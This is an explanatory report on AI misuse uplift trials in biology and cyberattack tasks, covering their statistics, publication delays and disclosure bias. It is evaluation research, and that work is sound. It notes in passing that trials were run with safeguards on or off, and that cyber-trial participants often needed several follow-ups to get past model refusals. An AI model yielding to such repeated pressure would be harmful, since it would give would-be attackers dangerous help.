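# Published and unpublished studies of AI misuse uplift, and the publication bias that secrecy can create

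## What is an uplift study, and when does it count as published?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. Researchers give some participants the AI and the rest an alternative, such as internet search, then compare the results. The uplift is the change in performance that the AI causes relative to that alternative. Such studies exist for programming, legal work and customer service, but the ones that matter most for security use tasks that stand in for building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Their results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs.

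A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for a model to answer, shows what the model can get right, but not whether an untrained person will ask the right question, notice a wrong reply or manage the work by hand. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The paper traces the method to medicine, where the randomised controlled trial is the standard way to establish that a treatment causes an outcome. Uplift studies can be hard to find. Some appear as long papers with every count, some as a sentence in a company's report, and three of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews will probably never be published.

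The word "uplift" also has other senses. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) use "harmful capability uplift" to mean the extra harm a user can do with a model beyond what conventional tools already allow. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the word for differences between one model version and the next, with no human participants. The same paper objects that "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is fair, since uplift in the sense used by most trials can be zero or negative, as when an AI makes no difference or leaves people worse off.

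### One small trial, worked through

Suppose 100 people with no laboratory training attempt a task. Researchers randomly assign 50 of them to a group that may use an AI system and the internet. The other 50 may use only the internet and form the control group, whose results are compared with those of the AI group. Ten people succeed with the AI and five succeed without it.

The success rates are 20 percent and 10 percent, a difference of 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the success rate with the AI divided by the success rate without it, or 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often death or illness. Some papers give an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures in each group. The odds here are 10 to 40 with the AI and 5 to 45 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. All three figures describe the same 15 successes, so a claim that an AI "doubles"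 performance is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based biology questions, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, and gives an odds-ratio interval for that figure. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a ratio of roughly 3.4.

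How much does the invented trial settle? Another random draw would have put different people in each group and produced different counts. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty: it is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. For a risk ratio, the usual approximation works on the logarithm of the ratio and needs only the four counts:

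standard error of ln(risk ratio) = √(1/10 − 1/50 + 1/5 − 1/50) = √0.26 ≈ 0.51

The logarithm of 2.0 is 0.69. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives an interval for the ratio from 0.74 to 5.4. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with the AI cutting the success rate by a quarter, having no effect, or multiplying it by five. If each group had 500 people and the success rates stayed the same, the interval for the ratio would shrink to between 1.5 and 2.7.

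Ratios are also unreliable when almost nobody in the control group succeeds. If nobody does, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating this case as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has enabled someone to do a task they couldn't do without it, and giving it the highest level of scrutiny. Small trials trigger this flag too easily. If a control group of 50 has a true success rate of 5 percent, it will record no successes in about one trial in 13, and a single success in the AI group will then make the ratio infinite.

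### What changes the answer

Measured uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. If the control group in the invented trial had only a textbook, and two people succeeded instead of five, the risk ratio would be 5.0 with the same AI. Paskov and colleagues found that control groups vary widely across studies. Some are restricted to basic internet search, while others can consult human experts or use other software. Keeping AI out of the control group is also getting harder as search engines build it in. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, including the AI summaries on search pages, but four of the 76 control participants still reported occasional use.

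That study is a wet-lab trial, an uplift study in which participants do physical laboratory work rather than answer questions or write plans. It ran for eight weeks with 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A different pool of participants could have produced a different result, though it is not obvious in which direction. Experts have less to gain because they can often do the task already, but they are also better at spotting bad answers and asking precise questions. Skill with AI matters separately from skill in the subject. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in AI use before randomly assigning them to groups.

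The model can change while a study is running. In the wet-lab trial, participants gained access to two new models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, during the final weeks, so the result reflects a changing mix of mid-2025 systems. The researchers knew the dates of those changes, but an interviewee in the Paskov study described a model that began refusing requests it had previously accepted, even though its name stayed the same.

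A trial's results also depend on safeguards. Developers often add classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and a trial can run with them on or off. A trial with the classifiers on estimates what an ordinary user gets from the product, while one with them off, like the trial by Hong and colleagues, comes closer to what someone could get by evading the safeguards. Two sound trials of the same model could disagree for this reason alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that a claim from a trial name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the outcome, the period, and the size of the effect with its interval, a standard few one-line summaries could meet.

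### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

A null result is a failure to find a statistically significant difference. In the wet-lab trial, 4 of 77 participants with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core sequence of tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase in success but includes a doubling.

The reason is low power, which is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned their sample on the assumption that about 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the AI group would succeed, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (an odds ratio of 2.0). They acknowledge the problem,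 but a reader who sees only "no significant difference" would not know about it.

Methodologists disagree about which error matters more. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and they give a fivefold increase as an example. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more weight to false positives, because the field is young, and recommends a stricter threshold of statistical significance, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A stricter threshold lowers power unless the trial has more participants. By the standard formula, distinguishing a 20 percent success rate from a 10 percent one with 95 percent power takes about 330 people per group at the usual threshold and about 500 at the stricter one. Distinguishing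 50 percent from 10 percent takes only about 30 per group at the usual threshold. Among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the median had 110 participants in total. Studies of that size can detect a dramatic effect but will often miss a doubling, and whether a doubling matters depends on the threat, not on a statistical test. For misuse trials, prioritizing power seems sounder, because a null result is the finding most likely to reassure people who are deciding on a release.

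(Correction: the sentence above should read "For misuse trials the priority on power seems the sounder one, because a null result is the finding most likely to reassure people who are deciding on a release.")

Even a large trial measures uplift only on the task it includes. As one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

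### Degrees of disclosure

Medicine has argued about hidden trials for decades, and McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, conclude that no simple division into published and unpublished exists. Uplift studies also vary by degree. From most open to least, the degrees are:

1. A peer-reviewed paper. Outside specialists have examined the work before publication, and readers can see the methods and results.
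2. A preprint with methods. The authors post a full paper without waiting for peer review, as Hong and colleagues did.
3. A summary in a system card, the report a developer issues with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Readers typically get a headline figure and little about how the trial worked.
4. A mention without numbers, such as a statement that a trial found no significant uplift.
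5. A result that only a government or a client has seen.
6. No disclosure. The public may not know that the trial took place.

A trial is summary-only if the public knows of it only through a system card or a bare mention. It is undisclosed if the public has no result, even if others have seen one. Drug regulators can hold many trial results that remain unpublished. McGauran and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 900 trials in the US regulator's reviews of 90 new drugs, and only 43 percent of those trials had been published.

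This order is rough, since a thorough preprint can give readers more to check than a short journal article. For weighing evidence, the important distinction is between the preprint and the system card. In *ROB-ME*, a tool for judging how missing evidence affects reviews of medical research, Page, Sterne and colleagues define a study result as an estimate with a measure of its precision. By that standard, a ratio without an interval is an incomplete result, and "no significant difference" on its own provides neither the estimate nor its precision.

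### Missing studies, missing details and publication bias

Readers can ask for details that a published study leaves out, but they may not know that an unpublished study exists. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. By their account, four give no sample size and four give no numerical result, with one lacking both, so only two of the nine report both. In one Anthropic trial on their list, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the sample size, outside readers can't tell whether the AI helped little or the trial was too small to show that it helped.

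Publication bias is the distortion that arises when a study's chance of publication depends on what it found. If studies stayed private for reasons unrelated to their findings, the public record would be smaller but not biased. McGauran and colleagues recount a well-documented case involving antidepressants. The US regulator judged 38 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Of the positive trials, 37 were published. Of the others, 22 were not, and 11 of the 14 that were published conveyed a positive outcome. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator had judged 51 percent of all the trials positive.

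Misuse trials may also be kept secret because their results can be an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as which step of a dangerous task an AI helps with most. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it. Such caution can cause publication bias, because a trial that finds large uplift reveals more hazardous information than one that finds none. Commercial motives may lead companies to withhold different results, so the direction of the overall bias is not obvious in advance.

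## How many uplift studies stay unpublished, and how long do the others take?

No register lists every uplift study, so nobody can count the ones that are never published. The closest thing to an estimate comes from Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND, who interviewed people who run such studies in July and August 2025. Of the 16 studies discussed, they counted nine as published, four as under review and three as not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Seven of the 16 examined misuse.

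About one uplift study in five appears to stay unpublished, but this figure is not very reliable, mainly because of how the researchers found their interviewees.

### Whom the interviewers reached

The team approached 53 people and interviewed 16, or 30 percent, though the paper gives a participation rate of 32 percent, which would be 17 people. Seven interviewees worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each at a government body, an AI company and another kind of organisation. Fourteen of the 16 worked for institutions based in the United States.

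To recruit interviewees, the researchers searched Google Scholar for articles dated between January 2023 and June 2025, pairing terms such as "human uplift" with phrases about access to AI. Of the 106 distinct articles they found, only ten reported an experiment that compared people with and without direct access to a language model. Those ten covered subjects such as law, teaching and competitive debating, and none dealt with misuse. The researchers invited the lead or corresponding authors, then added other researchers whose published studies two senior team members knew about. They also contacted people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, whose system cards mentioned uplift studies. At the end of each interview they asked for one or two more names, a method known as snowball sampling.

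This kind of search finds people through papers or colleagues, so it will tend to miss a contractor who ran one confidential trial for a developer and was never publicly credited. Paskov and colleagues noticed that later interviewees often named people already on their list, and took this as a sign that they had found nearly everyone they could reach. That is plausible for academics and non-profit researchers, but less so for company employees. Only one company employee took part, despite repeated attempts to recruit more, and the team thinks limits on disclosure explain this better than a lack of company studies.

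Interviewers first asked whether the person's most recent substantial, completed study had been published and, if not, whether and when the person intended to publish it. The paper doesn't report any answers to "when". The script also didn't define "published", so one person might say yes because a preprint was online, while another might say no even though a system card already included the headline result. The three studies not expected to appear could therefore be summary-only trials, undisclosed trials or a mixture.

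The interviewees had also worked on studies other than these 16. Ten people had worked on only one study, but the others had worked on two or more, and at least one person had worked on six. If no two interviewees had worked on the same study, the group had worked on at least 26, so ten or more were not discussed.

### What three out of 16 can support

Suppose, for a moment, that the 16 studies were a random sample of all uplift studies. Three out of 16 is 19 percent. The simplest formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives a lower limit slightly below zero, which is impossible for a proportion. Wilson's formula avoids this problem and suits small samples better. With p = 3/16, n = 16 and z = 1.96:

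interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) = (0.308 ± 0.226) / 1.24

Even under ideal sampling, the share of studies that stay unpublished could be from about 7 to 43 percent.

The interval does not account for the sampling, which was far from ideal. A cruder calculation gives some idea of how much that could matter. It assumes that each of the 37 people who did not take part had run one study. If all 37 of those studies were public, 3 of the 53 studies in total would be hidden, or 6 percent. If none were public, 40 would be hidden, or 75 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but nothing in the interviews narrows the range.

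The estimate that 19 percent of studies stay unpublished is more likely too low than too high, at least if company trials are part of the population. The sample started from published authors, which raises the published share, and people whose contracts forbid publication may not be free to give interviews either. Other factors push the estimate up. Asking about a person's latest study catches work before there has been much time to publish it, and a study that seems likely to stay unpublished may later be cleared for release.

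This count is almost no use for estimating how many misuse trials stay unpublished, because Paskov and colleagues do not break down publication status by subject. Between zero and three of the seven misuse studies may be among those not expected to appear, since a company could also have withheld a study of programming or office work for purely commercial reasons. That puts the unpublished share of misuse studies between 0 and 43 percent before accounting for sampling error. Applying Wilson's formula to each extreme widens the range to between 0 and 75 percent.

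The interviews show that some researchers have run uplift studies they never expect to publish, and these researchers probably don't all work for AI developers. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so unless that person described more than one of the three studies, people employed elsewhere described at least two.

### Lists of known trials

Listing every trial that has a public record gives a firmer number but measures something different. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) provides one such list. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The paper, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describes their own trial with 527 teams of non-experts. An appendix lists that trial alongside ten earlier studies with human participants, going back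 to 2023.

Nine of the 11 entries are controlled studies and so count as uplift studies here. The other two are a 2023 classroom exercise with no control group and a 2025 Amazon evaluation in which three specialists scored a model's answers to 120 prompts. The nine range from an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants to an Amazon study with 527 teams. Developers ran five of them, whereas companies supplied only one person in 16 in the interview sample.

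A separate search in mid-2026, limited to biology, covered Google Scholar and the main developers' system cards and found 11 trials with a control group. That count includes two studies, from RAND and OpenAI, twice because each involved participants at two levels of experience, so there are nine distinct studies. Amazon's table also has nine, but only five studies clearly appear in both. The biology search found Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists, which are missing from the table, but it missed Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, which the table includes. Together the two lists name at least 12 controlled studies.

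So neither list is complete, even for disclosed trials. The overlap between the lists also can't show how many trials left no public trace, which is the number in question here. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, but applied to trials, this method would estimate only the number that a search has some chance of finding. The list of nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled has the same limitation.

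Both lists also have gaps because of how they were compiled. Gupta and colleagues give no search method for their table, and all its entries concern CBRN threats. The other search deliberately excluded cybersecurity. Neither list shows that cybersecurity trials exist, but one person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a study in which participants played the role of attackers. The Google Scholar search behind the interview study used English terms, and Paskov and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to countries where researchers work in other languages.

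Even well-known trials can be hard to classify. Gupta and colleagues write in their main text that OpenAI's and Anthropic's early assessments lacked control groups, but their table lists the OpenAI study as a randomised trial and the Anthropic study as a controlled trial with three arms. A count of controlled trials would therefore depend on whether it used the text or the table.

The same paper shows how an inventory can miss a trial that has been partly made public. Amazon's team found material uplift in the radiological domain, changed the model's training and content filters, and tested it again. Gupta and colleagues report in one sentence that the revised model no longer exceeded their thresholds, but they give no number of participants and no scores. If new participants took part, the follow-up was another uplift study, and arguably the more important one for a release decision, because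 it tested the model with its safeguards in place. It is at best a summary-only trial inside a fully written paper, and the table has no row for it.

### How old the results are when they appear

Four of the 16 studies in the interviews were under review. These are better treated as delayed than as hidden, though a delayed study may never come out. If all four were published, 13 of the 16 would be public. If none were, the number unpublished would rise from three to seven, or 44 percent of the total. The paper does not specify the kind of review, and its May 2026 version still gives the four studies' status as of the previous summer.

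Peer review suits uplift studies poorly because AI models change so quickly. A reviewer who sees a trial of last year's model may reasonably ask how a newer one would do. Researchers can run a new model on a benchmark in an afternoon, but one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that answering this question with an uplift study would require recruiting a new group of participants. Posting a preprint avoids the wait for a journal, but analysis, writing and any security review still take time.

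The table below gives the timing of five trials. RAND's trial, an early randomised test of planning for biological attacks, used models that Gupta and colleagues date to summer 2023. Anthropic ran its trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 before releasing the models and summarised the result in their system card.

| Trial | Participants tested | Results appeared | Models tested | Newer models available by then |
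|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Exact dates unclear; models from summer 2023 | January 2024 | Not named | Cannot be compared |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Before release in May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | None from Anthropic |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Around May 2025 | February 2026 | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
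| Hong and colleagues | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added late | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Not stated | July 2026 | An unnamed pre-release model | Cannot be compared |

The delay before publication is easiest to measure for the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, whose paper is dated 180 days after the last session and 237 days after the first. Some of that time went on safeguards against bias. The team registered its statistical plan and wrote its analysis code before learning which participants had used the AI, and an independent committee decided who had attended enough sessions to count as having followed the protocol. The paper gives no date for the advisory board's decision to authorise publication, so readers cannot tell how long the security review took.

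The two models added late had little chance to affect the result, since participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. Claude Opus 4, available from the start, was nine months old when the paper came out, and both Google and Anthropic had released more capable successors by then.

The timing of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is less exact. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, so the midpoint was near 22 May 2025, about nine months before publication. Some participants worked on their tasks over two months, so the gap between the last of them finishing and publication was somewhat shorter. Only 11 percent of participants used Opus 4, so the study mostly measured uplift from models that were already being superseded while it ran.

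These two papers appeared in the same month, although one found a large effect and the other found no significant effect. This is no evidence that findings influence how quickly studies are published, but two trials are too few to settle the question.

Anthropic published its result much sooner, on the day it released the model, but only as a summary. The trials with the fullest accounts took half a year or more to be published. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar tension between speed and rigour, and observe that a careful study of a long task can take months or years from design to completion. Developers are best placed to shorten the delay because they can test a model before outsiders have it, but this helps the public only if they publish enough detail for readers to interpret the result.

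Readers can't work out how long Amazon's trial took to publish, because the paper gives neither the testing dates nor the name of the model. Participants knew it only by the alias "FarSite". Amazon tested the model, changed it and tested it again before wider deployment. If the paper came out after that deployment, outsiders could not question the evidence until after the decision it was meant to inform.

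How much a delay matters depends partly on what the trial found. If an older model gave novices substantial help, a more capable successor probably can too, unless better safeguards prevent it. A null result goes out of date more easily, because a better model may arrive or people may get better at using the ones they have. Hong and colleagues, whose paper covered AI from the summer before it was published, warn that their results may be unsuitable as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models. They also mention newer tools specialised for biology that make fewer errors in some of the work their participants found hardest.

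## What do the fully reported trials show?

Apart from Amazon's trial, which found radiological uplift, six misuse trials make up most of the evidence that outsiders can examine. In five, people planned or carried out a long task, and none of these trials found a clear gain from AI on the task as a whole. In the sixth, people answered hard biology questions and solved problems at a computer, and AI helped them a great deal.

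### Planning an attack on paper

In RAND's attack-planning exercise, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest published in 2024, 36 experts, students and novices drew up plans for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had one of two AI models, which RAND called A and B. Plans written with model A scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans written with model B scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and even with AI the novices' plans had flaws that made success extremely unlikely. Because RAND did not name the models, nobody can repeat the comparison or work out how much newer systems have improved on them.

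OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, also from 2024, gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students either internet access alone or internet access plus the model. On a ten-point scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than biologists without it. The students' gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups were small. If scores typically varied by two points from person to person, a comparison of 25 people with 25 others would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

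RAND's participants used models with the public safeguards and ran into refusals, so their result partly reflects those safeguards. For its trial, OpenAI supplied a research-only version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Both trials used models from 2023 and measured only what people could write.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that tested practical work rather than writing. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task of about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The other five had only the internet.

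Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. The risk ratio is 3.0, but the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 20. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of five people with AI passed and one of the four remaining controls did. Those who failed could then try again, and one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without. The paper's text gives the second figure as three of five, and in a trial this small, that error lowers the risk ratio from 2.0 to 1.3.

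When participants got stuck, a specialist on staff also helped them, for instance with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. The results therefore apply to novices with an expert on call, help that someone working in secret would not have.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and what the AI contributes. While preparing the pilot, for example, they tried a version of ChatGPT that also handled speech and video, and its replies kept referring to a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations can explain a result, as they later did for a much larger trial, but they can't establish whether a model doubles the number of people who succeed.

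The authors held back little about the work itself. The task was harmless, so they could describe the materials and the procedure openly.

### The wet-lab trial

Hong and colleagues designed their trial so that staff could not help participants who got stuck. For each of the five tasks, participants received a goal but no instructions. Participants, four-fifths of them undergraduates, had to find a method, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

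Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Without AI (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
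| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The trial's best evidence of uplift is from the cell task. The one-sided P value was 0.059, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of AI about 6 percent of the time. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, against 63 percent of those without, and the P value fell to 0.025. The evidence is still weak. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that AI hinders people, would roughly double the P values. The team also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and leaving out people who missed sessions can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

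The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the core sequence, which four of its participants finished, compared with five in the control group. If success on each of the three core tasks were independent, multiplying the success rates would predict one or two finishers in the AI group and about one in the control group. The same few people evidently tended to succeed at several tasks, partly because the rules required participants to succeed with cells before attempting the virus. The headline result therefore depended on a few able participants and on which group they happened to be assigned to.

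Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that interval. For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, while the raw counts give 0.79. The model's ratio is above 1 because it also draws on tasks where the AI group did better. The team devised this analysis after the trial had produced so few completions, so it is more useful as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

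In a step-by-step comparison, the AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 monitored steps according to the paper, or 16 of 17 according to Active Site. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look because the steps are not independent tests, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones.

The result surprised subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction), who had expected 12 percent of the control group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. One of the trial's organisers reports in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards. According to the same post, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, which helps explain why no comparable trial exists.

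Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. Those who used the AI most were no more likely to succeed with the cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

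The team published its preregistration material, analysis plan and code, but its list of public materials does not include the participants' chat transcripts or laboratory notebooks. The ten-member advisory board that authorised publication included one representative from Sentinel Bio and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Both organisations helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. Nothing suggests that the funders influenced publication either, but the finding was reassuring, so this case can't show whether the board would have cleared an alarming one.

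### Hard questions instead of laboratory work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study that found the large effect, came from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models. It covers eight sets of tasks and two groups of biology novices. Ten people without a scientific background answered six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet search alone. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer-based problems. Most did one task, with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

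Participants did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. They scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it on a virology troubleshooting test, and 41 percent against 10 on a test about human pathogens. The overall odds ratio was 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the direction of the effect is clear. It is less clear how well the figure applies to novices in general, because there were only ten participants, and having each answer many questions doesn't make up for that.

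Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show that novices outperform experts who use the same tools. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, compared with 25 percent for novices with AI.

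One finding about safeguards is weaker than it appears. According to the abstract, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information, but that figure counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, which would include people who never mentioned the subject.

At least one team found a large effect and published it despite recognising the hazard. The researchers left out operational and instructional detail that could help someone do harm, and some of the question sets are proprietary. They published the rest because, they argued, concealing the finding would obscure a rapidly changing risk and hinder the response to it.

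### Simulated attacks on computers

Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because the whole task takes place on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people with limited skills carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

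Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps. Most estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, a gain that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think the AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going.

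RAND's public summary gives these estimates without confidence intervals, but a hypothetical example shows how wide one could be. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and 20 percent of the novices without AI finished, compared with 38 percent of those with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +38 percentage points. A trial of this size is too small to show whether novices gain more than skilled people. By contrast, OpenAI's 2024 trial found larger gains for experts, but its differences were not significant either.

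Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures also cover only people who finished. If AI helps some weaker participants finish, random assignment no longer ensures that the finishers in the AI and control groups are comparable.

Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. So this trial, unlike the wet-lab trial, measured AI with at least some working safeguards. The summary lists the types of skill the challenges tested but leaves out the attack steps.

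### Why a null result and a large effect can both be right

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two big biology studies and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, similarly concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

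A person answering a written question can pass on the model's reply, and since the models often did better alone, this would frequently have been the best strategy. In a laboratory, participants who get a correct reply still have to recognise the right equipment, keep their samples free of contamination and notice when something has gone wrong.

A trial that measures only whether people finish a job can also miss a real benefit from AI. Suppose the job has a planning stage and a hands-on stage. AI doubles the share of people with a sound plan, from 30 to 60 percent, and 10 percent of those with a sound plan manage the hands-on stage. The share who finish then rises from 3 to 6 percent. In a trial with 77 people per group, that is a difference of about two people, which would usually go undetected. The same doubling would be obvious in a study that scored only the plans. The two results are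 consistent, because AI is equally helpful in both.

The studies also differ in how much data each participant provides. The wet-lab trial's main outcome was a single yes or no per participant after eight weeks. Someone answering question sets provides many scores in that time, so researchers can detect an effect with far fewer people.

The participants also differed. Some people in the question-set study had experience of evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, and most of those who answered the written questions were paid staff working in person. Hong and colleagues suspect that many of their participants never learned to use the models to full effect, despite the training. But heavy use was not linked to success with the cells, which suggests that more practice of the same kind would not have been enough.

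Finally, the control groups had better alternatives to AI in some tasks than in others. AI brought no gain in only one task set, a long virology problem on which the control group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53. Every participant received the published paper that described the underlying method, and the researchers think this removed much of the advantage AI would otherwise have had in finding it. They also accidentally left an instruction out of the participants' prompt, which may have been another problem. In the wet-lab trial, the control group also had a good alternative to AI because it could watch videos of people doing the work.

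A lack of manual skill may not fully explain these results, because the cyber trial found a similar pattern without any laboratory work. Its participants got some help with the early steps but showed no clear gain in finishing the whole chain. Long tasks give people many chances to make mistakes, whether or not they involve physical work. Lacking manual skill may also be less of an obstacle outside a trial. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Neither biology study tested that combination.

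### A second look at the notebooks

Many readers took the wet-lab trial as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and struggle to put into words. In November 2026, analysts from SecureBio and RAND checked that explanation by using chat transcripts, laboratory notebooks and study metadata to reconstruct what participants had done (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

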